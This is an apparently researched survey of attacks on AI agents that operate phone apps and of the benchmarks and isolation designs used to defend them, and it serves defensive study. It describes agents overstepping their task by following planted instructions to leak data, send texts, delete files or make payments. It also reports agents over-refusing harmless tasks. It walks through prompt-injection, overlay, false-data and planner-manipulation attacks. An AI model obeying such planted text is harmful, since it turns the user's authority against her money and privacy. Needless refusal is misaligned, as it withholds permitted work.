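# Runtime defences for AI agents that act across phone apps, and how to test them

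## Agents that act across phone apps, and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in software, step by step, to complete a user's task. On a phone, it opens apps, reads what they display, taps and types. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts phone agents into three types: assistants that a manufacturer builds into the device, such as Honor's YOYO Assistant; ordinary apps from independent developers, such as Zhipu AI's AutoGLM; and research frameworks that control the phone from a connected PC. Google's Gemini assistant has a beta feature, screen automation, that books rides and orders food and groceries in a limited set of apps on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

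These agents read material that other people wrote, and they act with the user's authority in apps that hold money and private messages. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads, or where its taps land, may be able to use that authority against the user.

### The electricity bill

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Pay the electricity bill in my email and message my flatmate her half." The agent finds the bill in the mail app and reads the amount and the account to pay. It enters those details in the bank app and confirms the payment. Then it messages the flatmate in the chat app to tell her what she owes.

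The request contains almost none of the information the job needs; the payee, the amount and the account number all come from the email. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call this kind of job a context-dependent task, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do from what it finds along the way. They survey 78 papers and conclude that many existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks. A defence that stops the agent from acting on anything in the email will look very safe in a test, but the agent will not be able to pay the bill.

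The example goes somewhat beyond what Google supports. Google advises against screen automation for tasks that involve sensitive information, and Gemini may hand control back to the user to enter payment details or finalise a transaction. But *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes other phone agents whose tasks range from messaging and shopping to financial transactions.

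### Observe, decide, act, repeat

The agent begins each step by capturing the state of the screen. The model receives this capture, the user's request and a record of earlier steps, and returns one action, such as tapping a numbered button or typing text. Software around the model converts the action into a command, which the phone carries out. The agent then captures the updated screen. In the PC-based agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, this continues until the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops the run, or the agent reaches its step limit.

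*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between capturing the screen and acting on it in six open-source Android agents, and found that it ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. During that delay, a call may come in or another app may move to the front. Android delivers the agent's tap to whatever is now at those coordinates, and the agents in the study did not check which app that was.

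The loop also adds everything the agent reads to its context, the running text the model uses to work out its next action. The email is still there when the agent moves on to the banking app, and the contents of both apps are there when it writes to the flatmate.

### Three ways into an app

In some agents, the model takes a screenshot as input and outputs coordinates or a numbered element. This works with almost any app, but the screenshot can include details too faint for a person to notice.

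Other agents read the accessibility tree, the structured description of on-screen elements that Android provides to assistive software such as screen readers. It lists each element's text, its position and whether the user can tap it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) explains that agent frameworks favour the tree because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable than screenshots alone, but that an app can place text in the tree that never appears on the display. Many agents combine the tree with screenshots. The term "screen-driven agent" covers any agent that reads the screen in either form, or both, and acts by tapping and typing.

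The remaining route bypasses the screen by using declared app functions, which are operations that an app publishes for agents to call, with typed inputs and outputs. A bank could publish a payment function that takes a payee, an account number and an amount. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes such a system for phones with Android 16 or later. In one of its examples, the assistant finds a recipe in an email and adds the ingredients to a list in a shopping app. As in the electricity bill example, the agent takes information from one app and uses it in another. Typed inputs constrain the form of the call, but the agent can still fill them with values from an untrustworthy source.

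### What the agent does to the phone's walls

Android keeps apps apart by default. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that each app has its own user ID and runs in its own process, and that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the boundary between apps. An app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone without the necessary privileges. A game or mail app therefore cannot open the user's bank records.

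A screen-driven agent must cross these boundaries to be useful. Many agents do so through an accessibility service, a background program that can read the content of the active window as a tree, take screenshots and send gestures to the touch screen. Google intends these services only for helping users with disabilities, according to its *AccessibilityService* reference page, and only the user can turn one on, in the device settings. Other agents send commands through Android's debugging interface, and manufacturers' own assistants can use privileged system interfaces.

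The sandbox still keeps the agent out of the bank app's files, and an app can mark a window as secure so that a screenshot request fails. But the agent can see and touch nearly everything the user can, and it carries what it reads in one app into its decisions in the next. The kernel does not stop this flow of information because none of the operations involved break its rules.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. Qian and colleagues showed that an app with no dangerous permissions could send text messages, delete files and uninstall other apps through the agent. Permission checks did not prevent this because the agent was allowed to do all of these things.

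Declared functions do not remove the problem. Android lets only authorised system assistants call other apps' functions, and Google's *android.app.appfunctions* reference describes these callers as trusted. Authorisation establishes which assistant is calling, but not whose instructions it is following.

Giving the agent less access limits the damage. Google runs the app that Gemini needs in a virtual window on the phone, which keeps the assistant away from the rest of the device. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows. In the electricity bill example, however, the user would have to allow mail, bank and chat together, so harm could still pass between them.

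### Planted instructions and false facts

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads while doing the user's task. The message, page, file, notification or tool output that holds the instructions is called the carrier. Google warns on its help page for screen automation that such instructions could lead the agent to change a delivery address or place an order without confirmation.

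The attack works because an agent puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email into a single context, whereas conventional programs can take commands and data through separate interfaces. Markers in the context may show where each part begins, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes everything as one sequence of language, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

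Deivasigamani and colleagues tested nine carriers for planted text on two phone-agent frameworks, including a notification, the description of a calendar event and the notes field of a contact called "Mom". For eight of the nine, the planted text was an instruction to look up the phone's build number in the settings and report it. Across 420 trials, the aggregate attack success rate ranged from 0.15 to 0.82 depending on the framework and model. The result shows that agents will abandon or extend their task to follow a planted instruction, but because a build number is harmless, it does not show that they would have made a payment.

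An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data injection as a separate attack, in which the attacker supplies a false value, such as an account number, that the agent then uses in a sensitive operation. A filter that looks for commands would miss this attack because the value doesn't contain one.

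### Who the attackers are

A stranger who controls only the content they send can email the user, invite her to a calendar event or publish a web page that her agent may open. They cannot change her request, the model or the agent's software, run code on her phone, or draw over her bank app. They also cannot be sure that the agent will read that content. Kim and colleagues describe this type of attacker as the most constrained yet highly realistic, which seems right because anyone who knows the user's email address can attempt such an attack.

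An unprivileged app on the phone gives an attacker more options. The user has installed it, perhaps as a game or a notes app, and it has no root access and cannot modify the agent. The sandbox still prevents it from accessing the bank app's data. However, it can display anything in its own window and bring another app to the front without any special permission. It needs the user's permission to draw an overlay, a window on top of another app, but Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain this by deception. Unprivileged apps can therefore hold different permissions, and the result of any test depends on which ones the experimenters gave the hostile app.

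A malicious tool or app service is one that the agent itself calls. Its developer writes the name and description that the agent reads when choosing a tool, the code that runs, and the result that comes back. The developer also receives whatever data the agent passes in. Kim and colleagues report attacks through both descriptions and code. Android's declared functions also let honest developers influence the agent through text, since an app can supply guidance on how agents should combine several tools. A malicious tool cannot see parts of the task that the agent never sends it. It also cannot call other apps' functions itself, so it can reach the bank only by getting the agent to act for it.

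Each of the following attacks would spoil the electricity-bill task in a different way.

- **The changed account.** A stranger sends an email that appears to come from the electricity company and gives a new account number for payments. It contains no instruction to the agent. The agent does exactly what the user asked, and the money goes to the stranger.
- **The bank overlay.** An app with permission to draw over others covers part of the bank's payment screen. The agent reads a payee that the bank never displayed, or taps a button that is not the bank's.
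- **The leaking message.** Text in an email, or in the output of a malicious tool, tells the agent to include the user's bank balance and recent payments in the message to her flatmate. The recipient is correct and the user did ask for a message, so only the contents are wrong. An attacker profits if they can read the chat, for instance as a member of a household group, but the user loses her privacy either way.

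### AgentScan's list of attack surfaces

Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to list the weak points systematically. They reverse-engineered nine phone agents and built AgentScan, a semi-automated tool that installs hostile apps on a test phone and then runs the agent on preset tasks. The table below lists their 11 attack surfaces. An agent counts as affected if at least one trial succeeded.

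| Layer | Attack surface | What happens | Agents affected, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Malicious instructions | The request itself asks for something harmful | 5 |
| Language model | Glitch tokens | Malformed text in the request disrupts the model | 5 |
| Screen | Forged interface elements | A fake button or field imitates a real one | 6 |
| Screen | Forged apps | A fake app copies a real app's name and icon | 3 |
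| Screen | View-tree interference | An extra window alters the structure that the agent reads | 7 |
| Screen | Prompt injection via display | On-screen text contains instructions | 6 |
| Screen | Transparent overlay | An invisible window intercepts the tap | 7 |
| Screen | Pop-up interference | A pop-up appears just before the tap | 7 |
| System | Package name forgery | A fake app takes a real app's internal name | 4 |
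| System | Deeplink forgery | A hostile app intercepts a link into another app | 4 |
| System | Log leakage | The agent writes private data to the system log | 3 |

On average, an agent was vulnerable to 6.3 of the 11 attacks. The paper's introduction describes overlays and pop-ups as effective against every agent, but its results table shows that each worked on seven of nine. Some zeros also reflect how an agent is built. A forged package name could not work on agents that launch apps by tapping icons, but it worked on all four commercial agents, which launch apps through system calls.

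The experiments used GPT-4o, which several generations of newer models have since replaced, so the counts are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. The experiments are still useful for showing the kinds of attack that are possible, though they leave some out. Nearly all of them assume a hostile app on the phone. They cover attacks by a stranger only indirectly, because the researchers displayed their planted text in an overlay when an ordinary message could have carried it. They do not cover malicious tools.

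### Where a defence can act

One response is to train the model on examples of planted instructions until it tends to ignore them. The choice of model also matters, as changing it in one framework that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested cut the attack success rate from 0.75 to 0.15, with 40 trials for each model. A runtime defence protects the agent while it runs and is separate from the model's training. It may be a filter, a rule in code, a boundary between components or a question to the user.

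Some failures have to be caught by a check outside the model, because training the model to judge better cannot prevent them. For example, another app may come to the front after the agent captures the screen but before it taps, so the model's reasoning was correct for the captured screen but the screen has since changed. The model may also have no way to detect that the account number in a convincing email is false.

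The earliest defences check the input before the model reads it. They can test whether the bank screen really belongs to the bank, or search the email for planted instructions. These checks could catch the overlay and the leaking message, but they would probably miss the changed account, since a new account number looks like ordinary business correspondence.

A defence further in can control the context, meaning which material reaches each part of the agent and how it is labelled. It might keep the bank balance away from the component that writes to the flatmate. It might also record provenance, the source of each piece of data, so that the account number is still labelled "from an email" when it reaches the payment form.

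A defence can also constrain the agent's plan. If the agent commits to its steps before it opens the mailbox (read the bill, pay it, send one message), a planted instruction cannot add a fourth. It may still influence the content of the existing steps, as with the changed account and the leaking message.

A final check examines the proposed action before the phone carries it out. Code compares the action with a policy, an explicit rule on which actions are allowed with which arguments. For example, a rule that permits payments only to accounts the user has paid before would stop a payment to the changed account. This check is easier when the agent calls a declared function, where the account number is a named input, than when it taps a pair of coordinates, because the checker must first work out what the tap would do.

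Finally, the agent can ask the user, especially before a critical action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as paying, sending, deleting or installing. Google relies heavily on this. On its help page, it calls monitoring by the user the most important protection during screen automation and says that Gemini's safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. The question protects users better when it shows details that could reveal an attack. For example, "Pay the electricity bill?" gives a user no reason to refuse, but she might refuse if she saw the new account number beside the one she paid last month.

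## Measuring whether a defence works

Anyone testing a runtime defence needs to know how many attacks still succeed, which ordinary tasks the defence breaks, how much it slows the agent down and how often it interrupts the user. A test that counted only successful attacks would give a perfect score to an agent that never opened the mailbox, even though that agent couldn't do any task that involved reading email.

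### What to count

In the example of the leaking message, the agent may send the user's bank balance to her flatmate, or look the balance up and get stuck before sending it. It may ignore the planted text, pay the bill and send the right message. It may also ignore the text but fail to pay the bill, which is a stalled run. If it never finds the email, the run provides no evidence about the defence.

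| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Runs in which the agent does some or all of what the attacker wanted, divided by runs in which it met the attack | Harm that gets past the defence |
| Utility without an attack | Tasks completed, divided by all tasks | Ordinary work that the defence breaks |
| Utility under attack | Tasks completed safely, divided by attacked runs | Whether the user still gets her bill paid |
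| Stalled runs | Runs that resist the attack but leave the task unfinished, divided by attacked runs | Safety that comes from giving up |
| Runs that never meet the attack | Such runs, divided by all runs | Incapacity that could pass for safety |
| Wrongly blocked actions | Legitimate actions blocked, divided by legitimate actions proposed | False alarms |
| Delay | Extra seconds per step or task compared with the undefended agent | Cost in time |
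| Requests to the user | Questions asked, divided by tasks | Cost in attention |

False alarms show up only if the test includes harmless tasks. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk everyday tasks on emulated Android phones. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share an image over Bluetooth, and the image is harmless in the low-risk task but shows credit card details in the high-risk one. An agent running on Microsoft's Phi-4 model refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk tasks and completed only 3% of them.

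More cautious agents can also be slower. In a smaller comparison in the same study, an agent using GPT-4o refused 7% of high-risk tasks and took an average of 4.46 seconds per response. One using OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, refused 61% but took 18.32 seconds. On a phone, a slow check between the screen capture and the tap gives another app more time to move to the front.

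Lee and colleagues count a request for the user's consent as a refusal. This rightly credits an agent that asks before doing something risky, but the combined figure does not measure how often the user has to answer. A defence that asked ten questions while paying one bill could score the same as one that asked only about a new account number.

### How MobileWorldSafety tests an agent

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first five measures in the table, but gives utility without an attack for only one agent. The benchmark contains 142 tasks in 13 Android apps running on emulators. The user's request is always benign. The attacker controls only content that reaches the phone through ordinary channels, and cannot change the request, the agent's standing instructions or the scoring. This attacker is essentially the stranger from the previous section, although some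 tasks also include a malicious tool.

The planted text can sit in five kinds of carrier:

- a message addressed to the user, such as an email or SMS
- a web page
- a post or channel message in a shared community
- a record already on the phone, such as an invoice or calendar entry
- the output of an external tool that the agent calls

The researchers also sort the tasks by seven kinds of harm: disclosing sensitive information, exposing details that endanger the user's physical safety, causing financial loss, taking unauthorised actions, disrupting the phone or its data, fabricating content, and spreading harmful content to others.

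The researchers adapted the tasks from ordinary ones in MobileWorld, an existing benchmark of what phone agents can do. Of the 142 tasks, 66 use one app, 53 use two and 23 use three or more. The researchers simplified some of the harder cross-app tasks so that agents would reach the planted text before getting lost. For example, a task to look something up in a browser and email it became a task to reply to an email. These changes make the security results easier to interpret, but they leave the new benchmark with fewer long workflows like the electricity bill.

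The benchmark covers only part of that example. Email appears in 57 tasks, but none of the 13 apps is a banking app. The leaking message fits the benchmark's design well. The changed account fits less well, because every task contains a planted instruction, whereas the fraudulent email contains only a false number. The benchmark has no overlays or pop-ups, so it doesn't cover the bank overlay.

For each task, the researchers define a sign of harm that code can detect in the phone's final state, such as an email sent to the attacker's address. If the code finds it, the run counts as "executed", even if the agent also completed the user's task. If there is no sign of harm and the task is complete, the run counts as "defended". For all other runs, a language model assigns one of the three remaining labels based on the task, the agent's log and the screenshots. The table shows the results for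 one undefended agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model.

| Label | Meaning | Qwen3.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The agent carried out the attack | 59 |
| Partial | The agent took at least one step towards the harm but did not complete it | 5 |
| Defended | The agent resisted the attack and completed the task | 58 |
| Stalled | The agent resisted the attack but did not complete the task | 2 |
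| Run failed | The agent never reached the planted text | 18 |

A language-model judge is a potential weakness because it reads the same planted text as the agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark for agents that call tools, uses code to score runs, partly because a successful injection might also hijack the judge. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by using the judge only for unclear runs. They also had a human expert relabel all 76 unclear runs from two of the agents, and the expert agreed with the judge on 70.

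Most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text, which determines whether a run is included in the ASR calculation. Using the expert's labels would change the results little, raising the ASR for Gemini 3 Pro from 66.9% to 68.0% and leaving Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 47.5%.

### What the undefended agents did

The benchmark's formulas leave out the runs that failed before the agent met the attack. For Qwen3.5, the calculation is:

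- scorable runs = 142 − 18 = 124
- ASR = (59 executed + 5 partial) / 124 = 51.6%
- task completion under attack = 58 defended / 124 = 46.8%

The two stalled runs account for the remaining 1.6%. The next table gives the results for all six agents, along with the share of all 142 runs in which the attack fully or partly succeeded.

| Agent | Failed runs | Attacked runs (executed or partial) | ASR, scorable runs | Attacked share of all 142 | Task completion under attack |
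|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 87 | 66.9% | 61.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18 | 64 | 51.6% | 45.1% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 58 | 49.2% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 57 | 47.5% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 36 | 47 | 44.3% | 33.1% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 36 | 40.4% | 25.4% | 47.2% |

The first four are general-purpose models, and the last two are specialised for operating screens. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. The result does not seem to depend on the simple software the researchers built around the models. When they ran Qwen3.5 in a more elaborate framework with planning, memory and error recovery, its ASR was 52.3%.

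Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 on the same 142 tasks with no attack present, and it completed 89, compared with 58 under attack. They report that most of the runs the attacker derailed would have failed anyway, and suggest that a struggling agent may follow a planted instruction because it offers an easy next step. If this is right, testers should not limit the ASR to tasks the agent can normally complete, because that would leave out many successful attacks.

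Planted text in tool output had the lowest ASR of the five carriers for every agent. Under attack, Qwen3.5's completions fell from 15 to 14 in the 22 tasks that use external tools, and from 59 to 35 in the 90 tasks that use only the screen. The researchers attribute the difference to the strict format of tool responses, which would be encouraging for declared app functions. However, 22 tasks is a small sample. AgentDojo placed all of its attacks in tool output, and GPT-4o followed them in 92% of cases in its simulated Slack workspace. The models and the planted text were different, but the result shows that delivering text through a tool does not make it safe.

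### When a weak agent looks safe

The attack succeeded, fully or partly, in 36 of the 89 runs in which MAI-UI-8B reached the planted text, a rate of 40.4%. Counting all 142 runs lowers the rate to 25.4%, which suggests that the agent resists roughly three attacks in four, but in 53 of those runs it never reached the text.

Even the second figure may make the agent look safer than it is. The 89 tasks are the ones that MAI-UI-8B could navigate, and they may be easier than the 130 behind Gemini 3 Pro's ASR or involve different carriers. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks on which both agents reached the planted text. A defence may also make an agent fail before it reaches the planted text. Attacks the agent never met can then look like attacks the defence prevented, unless the tester separately records whether the agent reached the text.

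*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different denominator. Its vulnerability rate leaves out every run in which the agent failed its task without falling for the attack, including runs that MobileWorldSafety would label as stalled. Suppose an agent meets the attack in 100 runs, falls for it in 50 and completes the task safely in the other 50. If a defence then turns 20 of the successful attacks into stalled runs, the ASR falls from 50% to 30% (30 of 100 runs), but the vulnerability rate falls only to 37.5% (30 of 80). Both figures are legitimate, but they are not comparable. The difference matters in practice because stalled runs multiplied when the MobileWorldSafety researchers added defences.

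Another approach is to record how far each attack gets. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents against eight attacks, with ten trials of each combination. It recorded whether the agent noticed the planted content, whether it planned to follow it and whether it completed the whole attack. It also gave each agent a harmless task corresponding to each attack, to check whether the agent could do that kind of work.

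In one attack, a message asked the agent to find a one-time passcode elsewhere on the phone and forward it. Three of the agents, AutoDroid, M3A and T3A, never completed the attack, but for different reasons:

- AutoDroid never noticed the planted text, and it also failed all ten of the harmless tasks.
- M3A completed all ten harmless tasks. It planned to follow the planted instruction in seven of the ten attacked runs, but typically got stuck after finding the code.
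- T3A completed all ten harmless tasks and noticed the planted text every time, but never tried to follow it.

All three agents have a success rate of zero by the study's strictest measure, but only T3A's result is evidence of resistance. M3A's result also depends on how success is defined. MobileWorldSafety counts a concrete step towards the harm as a partial success, so it would probably count many of M3A's seven attempts as partial successes.

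Du and colleagues found a similar false impression of safety when they changed the model behind M3A. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent ignored a malicious advertisement in all ten runs. But it also ignored helpful advice that the researchers then put on the screen, so the model was apparently not using the on-screen text at all.

### Which attackers the other tests assume

MobileSafetyBench includes 50 tasks with instructions planted in text messages, social media posts and similar content. In one, the user asks the agent to review a text message, and the message tells the agent to sell her shares. Lee and colleagues prompted the agents to consider safety before acting, but the agents defended against the attack in only 3 of the 50 tasks with GPT-4o, 8 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 15 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted defences rather than successful attacks, so GPT-4o's ASR was not necessarily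 94%.

The same study gives a reason to test complete agents. GPT-4o detected the risk in 92% of cases when the researchers showed it the risky content by itself and asked about it, but it handled only 36% of the risks appropriately when it was operating the phone. Testing a model on isolated messages may therefore make it look much safer than it will be in use.

GhostEI-Bench comes closest to the bank overlay. In 75 of its 110 cases, a deceptive overlay or text-message pop-up appears while the agent is working. A helper app on the emulator displays it when the agent takes a particular action, such as opening an app. For the overlays, the helper stands in for a hostile app with permission to draw over other apps. The other 35 cases involve no such attacker. In 24 of them the user's own request is harmful, and in 11 the phone already contains sensitive information that the agent might mishandle.

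The headline vulnerability rate combines all of these cases, so it cannot show how well an agent handles overlays alone. It was 16.4% for GPT-5 (12 of 73 runs) and between 40% and 56% for the other ten combinations of model and framework in the main comparison. A language-model judge assigns every label, so the risk of the judge being hijacked is a greater concern here than in MobileWorldSafety.

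The attackers in Du and colleagues' study work through advertisements, embedded web pages, emails and chat messages. The phone and its apps are trustworthy, except that an attacker who uses advertisements must first get malicious advertising code into an app. A full-screen advertisement in the middle of a task diverted the agents in an average of 9.4 out of 10 runs, compared with 1.3 for an email. But the agents were writing a note, so the email was only an interruption, whereas an agent paying the electricity bill has to open the email and act on it. In a separate test where the user asked for a reply to an email, the most capable agent, Mobile-Agent-E, sent a private phone number to the attacker in 7 out of 10 runs.

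In AgentDojo, the agent calls functions in simulated email, Slack, travel and banking services, with no phone or screen, so the benchmark is more relevant to declared app functions than to screen control. The attacker controls some of the data that the functions return. The 97 user tasks combine with the attacker's goals to make 629 test cases. One user task is to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker goal is to transfer as much money as possible to another account.

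The mix of tasks can strongly affect how good a defence looks. In one AgentDojo defence, the model chooses which tools it will need before it reads any untrusted data. This reduced GPT-4o's ASR to 7.5%, largely because many of the user's tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The electricity bill is this kind of case, because the agent needs the payment function whether the account number is genuine or false. A low average ASR would therefore be weak evidence that the defence protects the payment the user cares about most.

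AgentDojo's original results cover models from 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as having more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows. AgentDyn also includes third-party instructions that help with the task, which a defence should let through.

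| Test | Attacker | Work across apps | Closest part of the electricity-bill example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorldSafety | Stranger who sends or posts content; malicious tool | 76 of 142 user tasks use two or more Android apps | Leaking message |
| MobileSafetyBench | Author of planted messages and posts; sometimes the user | Attacks can lead from one app to another | Planted instruction in a message |
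| GhostEI-Bench | Source of an overlay or pop-up; sometimes the user | Some cases span several types of app | Bank overlay |
| Du and colleagues | Advertiser, web content provider or message sender | Several attacks cross apps, but most user tasks stay in one | Leaking message |
| AgentDojo | Someone who controls data that a tool returns | Tasks can chain many function calls, but in simulated services | Paying a bill |

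MobileWorldSafety gives the clearest evidence about users' tasks that span real apps. Testing the bank overlay or the payment itself requires something else.

### How much a small sample can show

Chen and colleagues ran each setting once because of the cost and report no error bars, but readers can estimate the uncertainty from the counts. For Qwen3.5, the attack succeeded in 64 of 124 scorable runs, a proportion of 0.516. The standard error is the square root of 0.516 × 0.484 / 124, or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.8 percentage points, so the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 42.8% to 60.4%.

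This range is too wide to establish that Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 47.5%, is any safer than Qwen3.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap between Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at 66.9%. Small improvements from a defence are therefore hard to detect. If a defence reduced the ASR from 52% to 42%, a test would need about 390 scorable runs with the defence and another 390 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results in pairs could reduce that number.

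Ten trials give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If the attack fails all ten times, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 31%. If it succeeds nine times, the interval runs from 56% to nearly 100%.

These intervals also assume that the test tasks resemble a random sample of the situations the agent will face. Researchers chose the tasks by hand, and an attacker can keep looking for an attack that works. Repeating the same 142 tasks would narrow the intervals, but would not show how the agent handles a bank app outside the benchmark or an attacker who has studied the defence.

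## Keeping applications separate inside the agent

An agent that handles mail, banking and chat in one context undoes much of the separation that Android maintains between those apps. Isolation restores some of it inside the agent, with a boundary that stops one application's content or code from reaching another's context, data or privileges. Developers use the word for three different boundaries:

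- **Separate execution:** the code of each app or tool runs in its own process or container, with a limited view of files and the network.
- **Separate context:** the model working with one app does not read material that came from another.
- **Separate privilege:** each component can take only the actions its job requires.

An agent can have any one kind of separation without the others. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. One of them, IronClaw, separates the execution of its tools but not their context. It runs tools in a sandbox that keeps their code away from most files and lets them contact only approved web addresses, but the output of every tool goes into the same model context. A tool that cannot access the user's mail can therefore still return text that changes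 what the model does with that mail.

Separate contexts do not guarantee separate privileges either. Several people can message the same agent, each in their own conversation. In a test of four agents, one user told the agent a secret and another user then asked for it. Each agent could open stored data from both conversations, and all four revealed the secret. When the researchers repeated the test on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the agent still looked up the secret but returned only a redacted version, and that redaction by the model was the secret's only protection.

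Li, Mallick and colleagues describe the remaining case in *ACE*, a paper presented in February 2026. They installed two ride-hailing apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, in IsolateGPT, which gives each app its own process and model. QuickRide could not operate MetroHail or alter its data, but it still raised the fare that the user saw for MetroHail, because one central model read both apps' answers in the same context before replying.

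### What four current agents lack

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the software around it as the kernel, tools as system calls, and the context as memory. Programs on an operating system exchange results through explicit channels such as files, but in the four agents, tools that run one after another leave their results in one shared context. The researchers found no deliberate isolation between tool calls in any of the agents, though some separation occurs by accident when an agent summarises a context that has grown too long.

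They then tried 16 attacks on each agent. The attacker was either another person with permission to message the agent or the developer of a skill, an add-on that the user installs. The table shows the two groups of attacks most relevant to isolation. An attack counts as successful if it worked at least once in three trials, and the totals leave out attacks that did not apply to an agent.

| Agent | Successful attacks on the agent's files, settings and credentials | Successful attacks across users, skills and memory |
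|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Nanobot | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, but the other three ran with one. Those three blocked 13 of the 15 attacks in the left-hand column but only 2 of the 13 in the right-hand column. Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was designed for, but it left users and skills exposed to one another. These attackers had more access than a stranger who can only send an email. Also, three trials give little evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

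Pirch and colleagues propose a scoped context for each tool call, containing only the data that the call needs, with explicit channels for input and output. For the electricity bill, the step that reads the email would return a payee, an account number and an amount. The payment step would receive only those three values from the mailbox. The step that writes to the flatmate would receive her name and the amount she owes. The software could also sanitise each result before passing it on, or label it with its source.

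The researchers argue that this is feasible but did not build it. IsolateGPT and ACE are working prototypes of a similar design, with boundaries around whole apps.

### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

In *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), the apps are third-party services that a chat assistant calls through functions. They resemble declared app functions more than apps on a phone screen. A central component, the hub, interacts with the user. Each app runs in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. The spoke can make only a limited set of system calls and can send network requests only to the app's own domain.

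The electricity bill might pass through the system as follows:

1. A planning model in the hub reads the user's request, earlier conversations and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the bank as the main app, with mail and chat to help.
2. The hub starts the bank's spoke. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data that the bank needs.
3. The bank's model works out that it needs the bill and asks the hub for a function such as "read email". It does not learn which mail app the user has installed.
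4. The hub returns the required format for the request and the answer, together with a temporary identifier for the mail spoke.
5. The bank's spoke sends its request through the hub, and the mail spoke answers by the same route. The user has to approve the messages in both directions.
6. The user also has to approve any irreversible action, such as making a payment or sending a message. She can give two apps permanent permission to work together, but she can't waive this last check.

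In the published design, ordinary code relays the messages and discards any in the wrong format. The hub also compares each request with its plan, and the permission dialog shows a warning if a spoke requests something the plan did not include.

The researchers tested IsolateGPT and an otherwise similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4, against 1,598 attacks. Of these, 1,054 came from InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that places instructions in the output of tools. The researchers added the other 544, which try to steal data held by the assistant itself. Without isolation, 20.2% of all the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and all of those dialogs carried a warning.

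The 7.6% is the share of attacks that reached a user warning, not the share that succeeded. None of these attacks succeeds if users refuse whenever they see a warning, as the evaluation assumes. If users approved every request, about 120 of the 1,598 attacks could go ahead. Attempts to steal one app's data through another reached a warning most often, in 13.6% to 19.1% of cases depending on the type of data.

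One case study resembles the leaking message. A malicious email told the assistant to send out a sensitive document from the user's cloud drive and then delete the evidence. The system without isolation did both. In IsolateGPT, the mail app's model also tried to follow the instructions, but it needed the user's permission to access the drive, and the attack failed when the user refused.

In another case, which involved no attacker, a user gave a medical app her personal details, including her recent heart surgery, and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the assistant included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT prompted her for permission before sharing the data.

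### How an app's answer got past the boundary

Li and colleagues found a weakness in the public version of IsolateGPT. A second model in the hub, which they call the execution manager, reads the raw output of the apps that have already run to decide which app to run next. The planning model also treats the apps' descriptions of themselves as trustworthy. The spokes are separate from one another, but text from all of them can reach the hub.

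The researchers demonstrated three attacks, all using the malicious QuickRide app:

- **Planner manipulation.** QuickRide's description told the planner to leave out MetroHail. The user asked for fares and received only QuickRide's.
- **Execution flow disruption.** QuickRide returned a false warning about all fare apps. The execution manager stopped before it had called MetroHail and reported a technical error.
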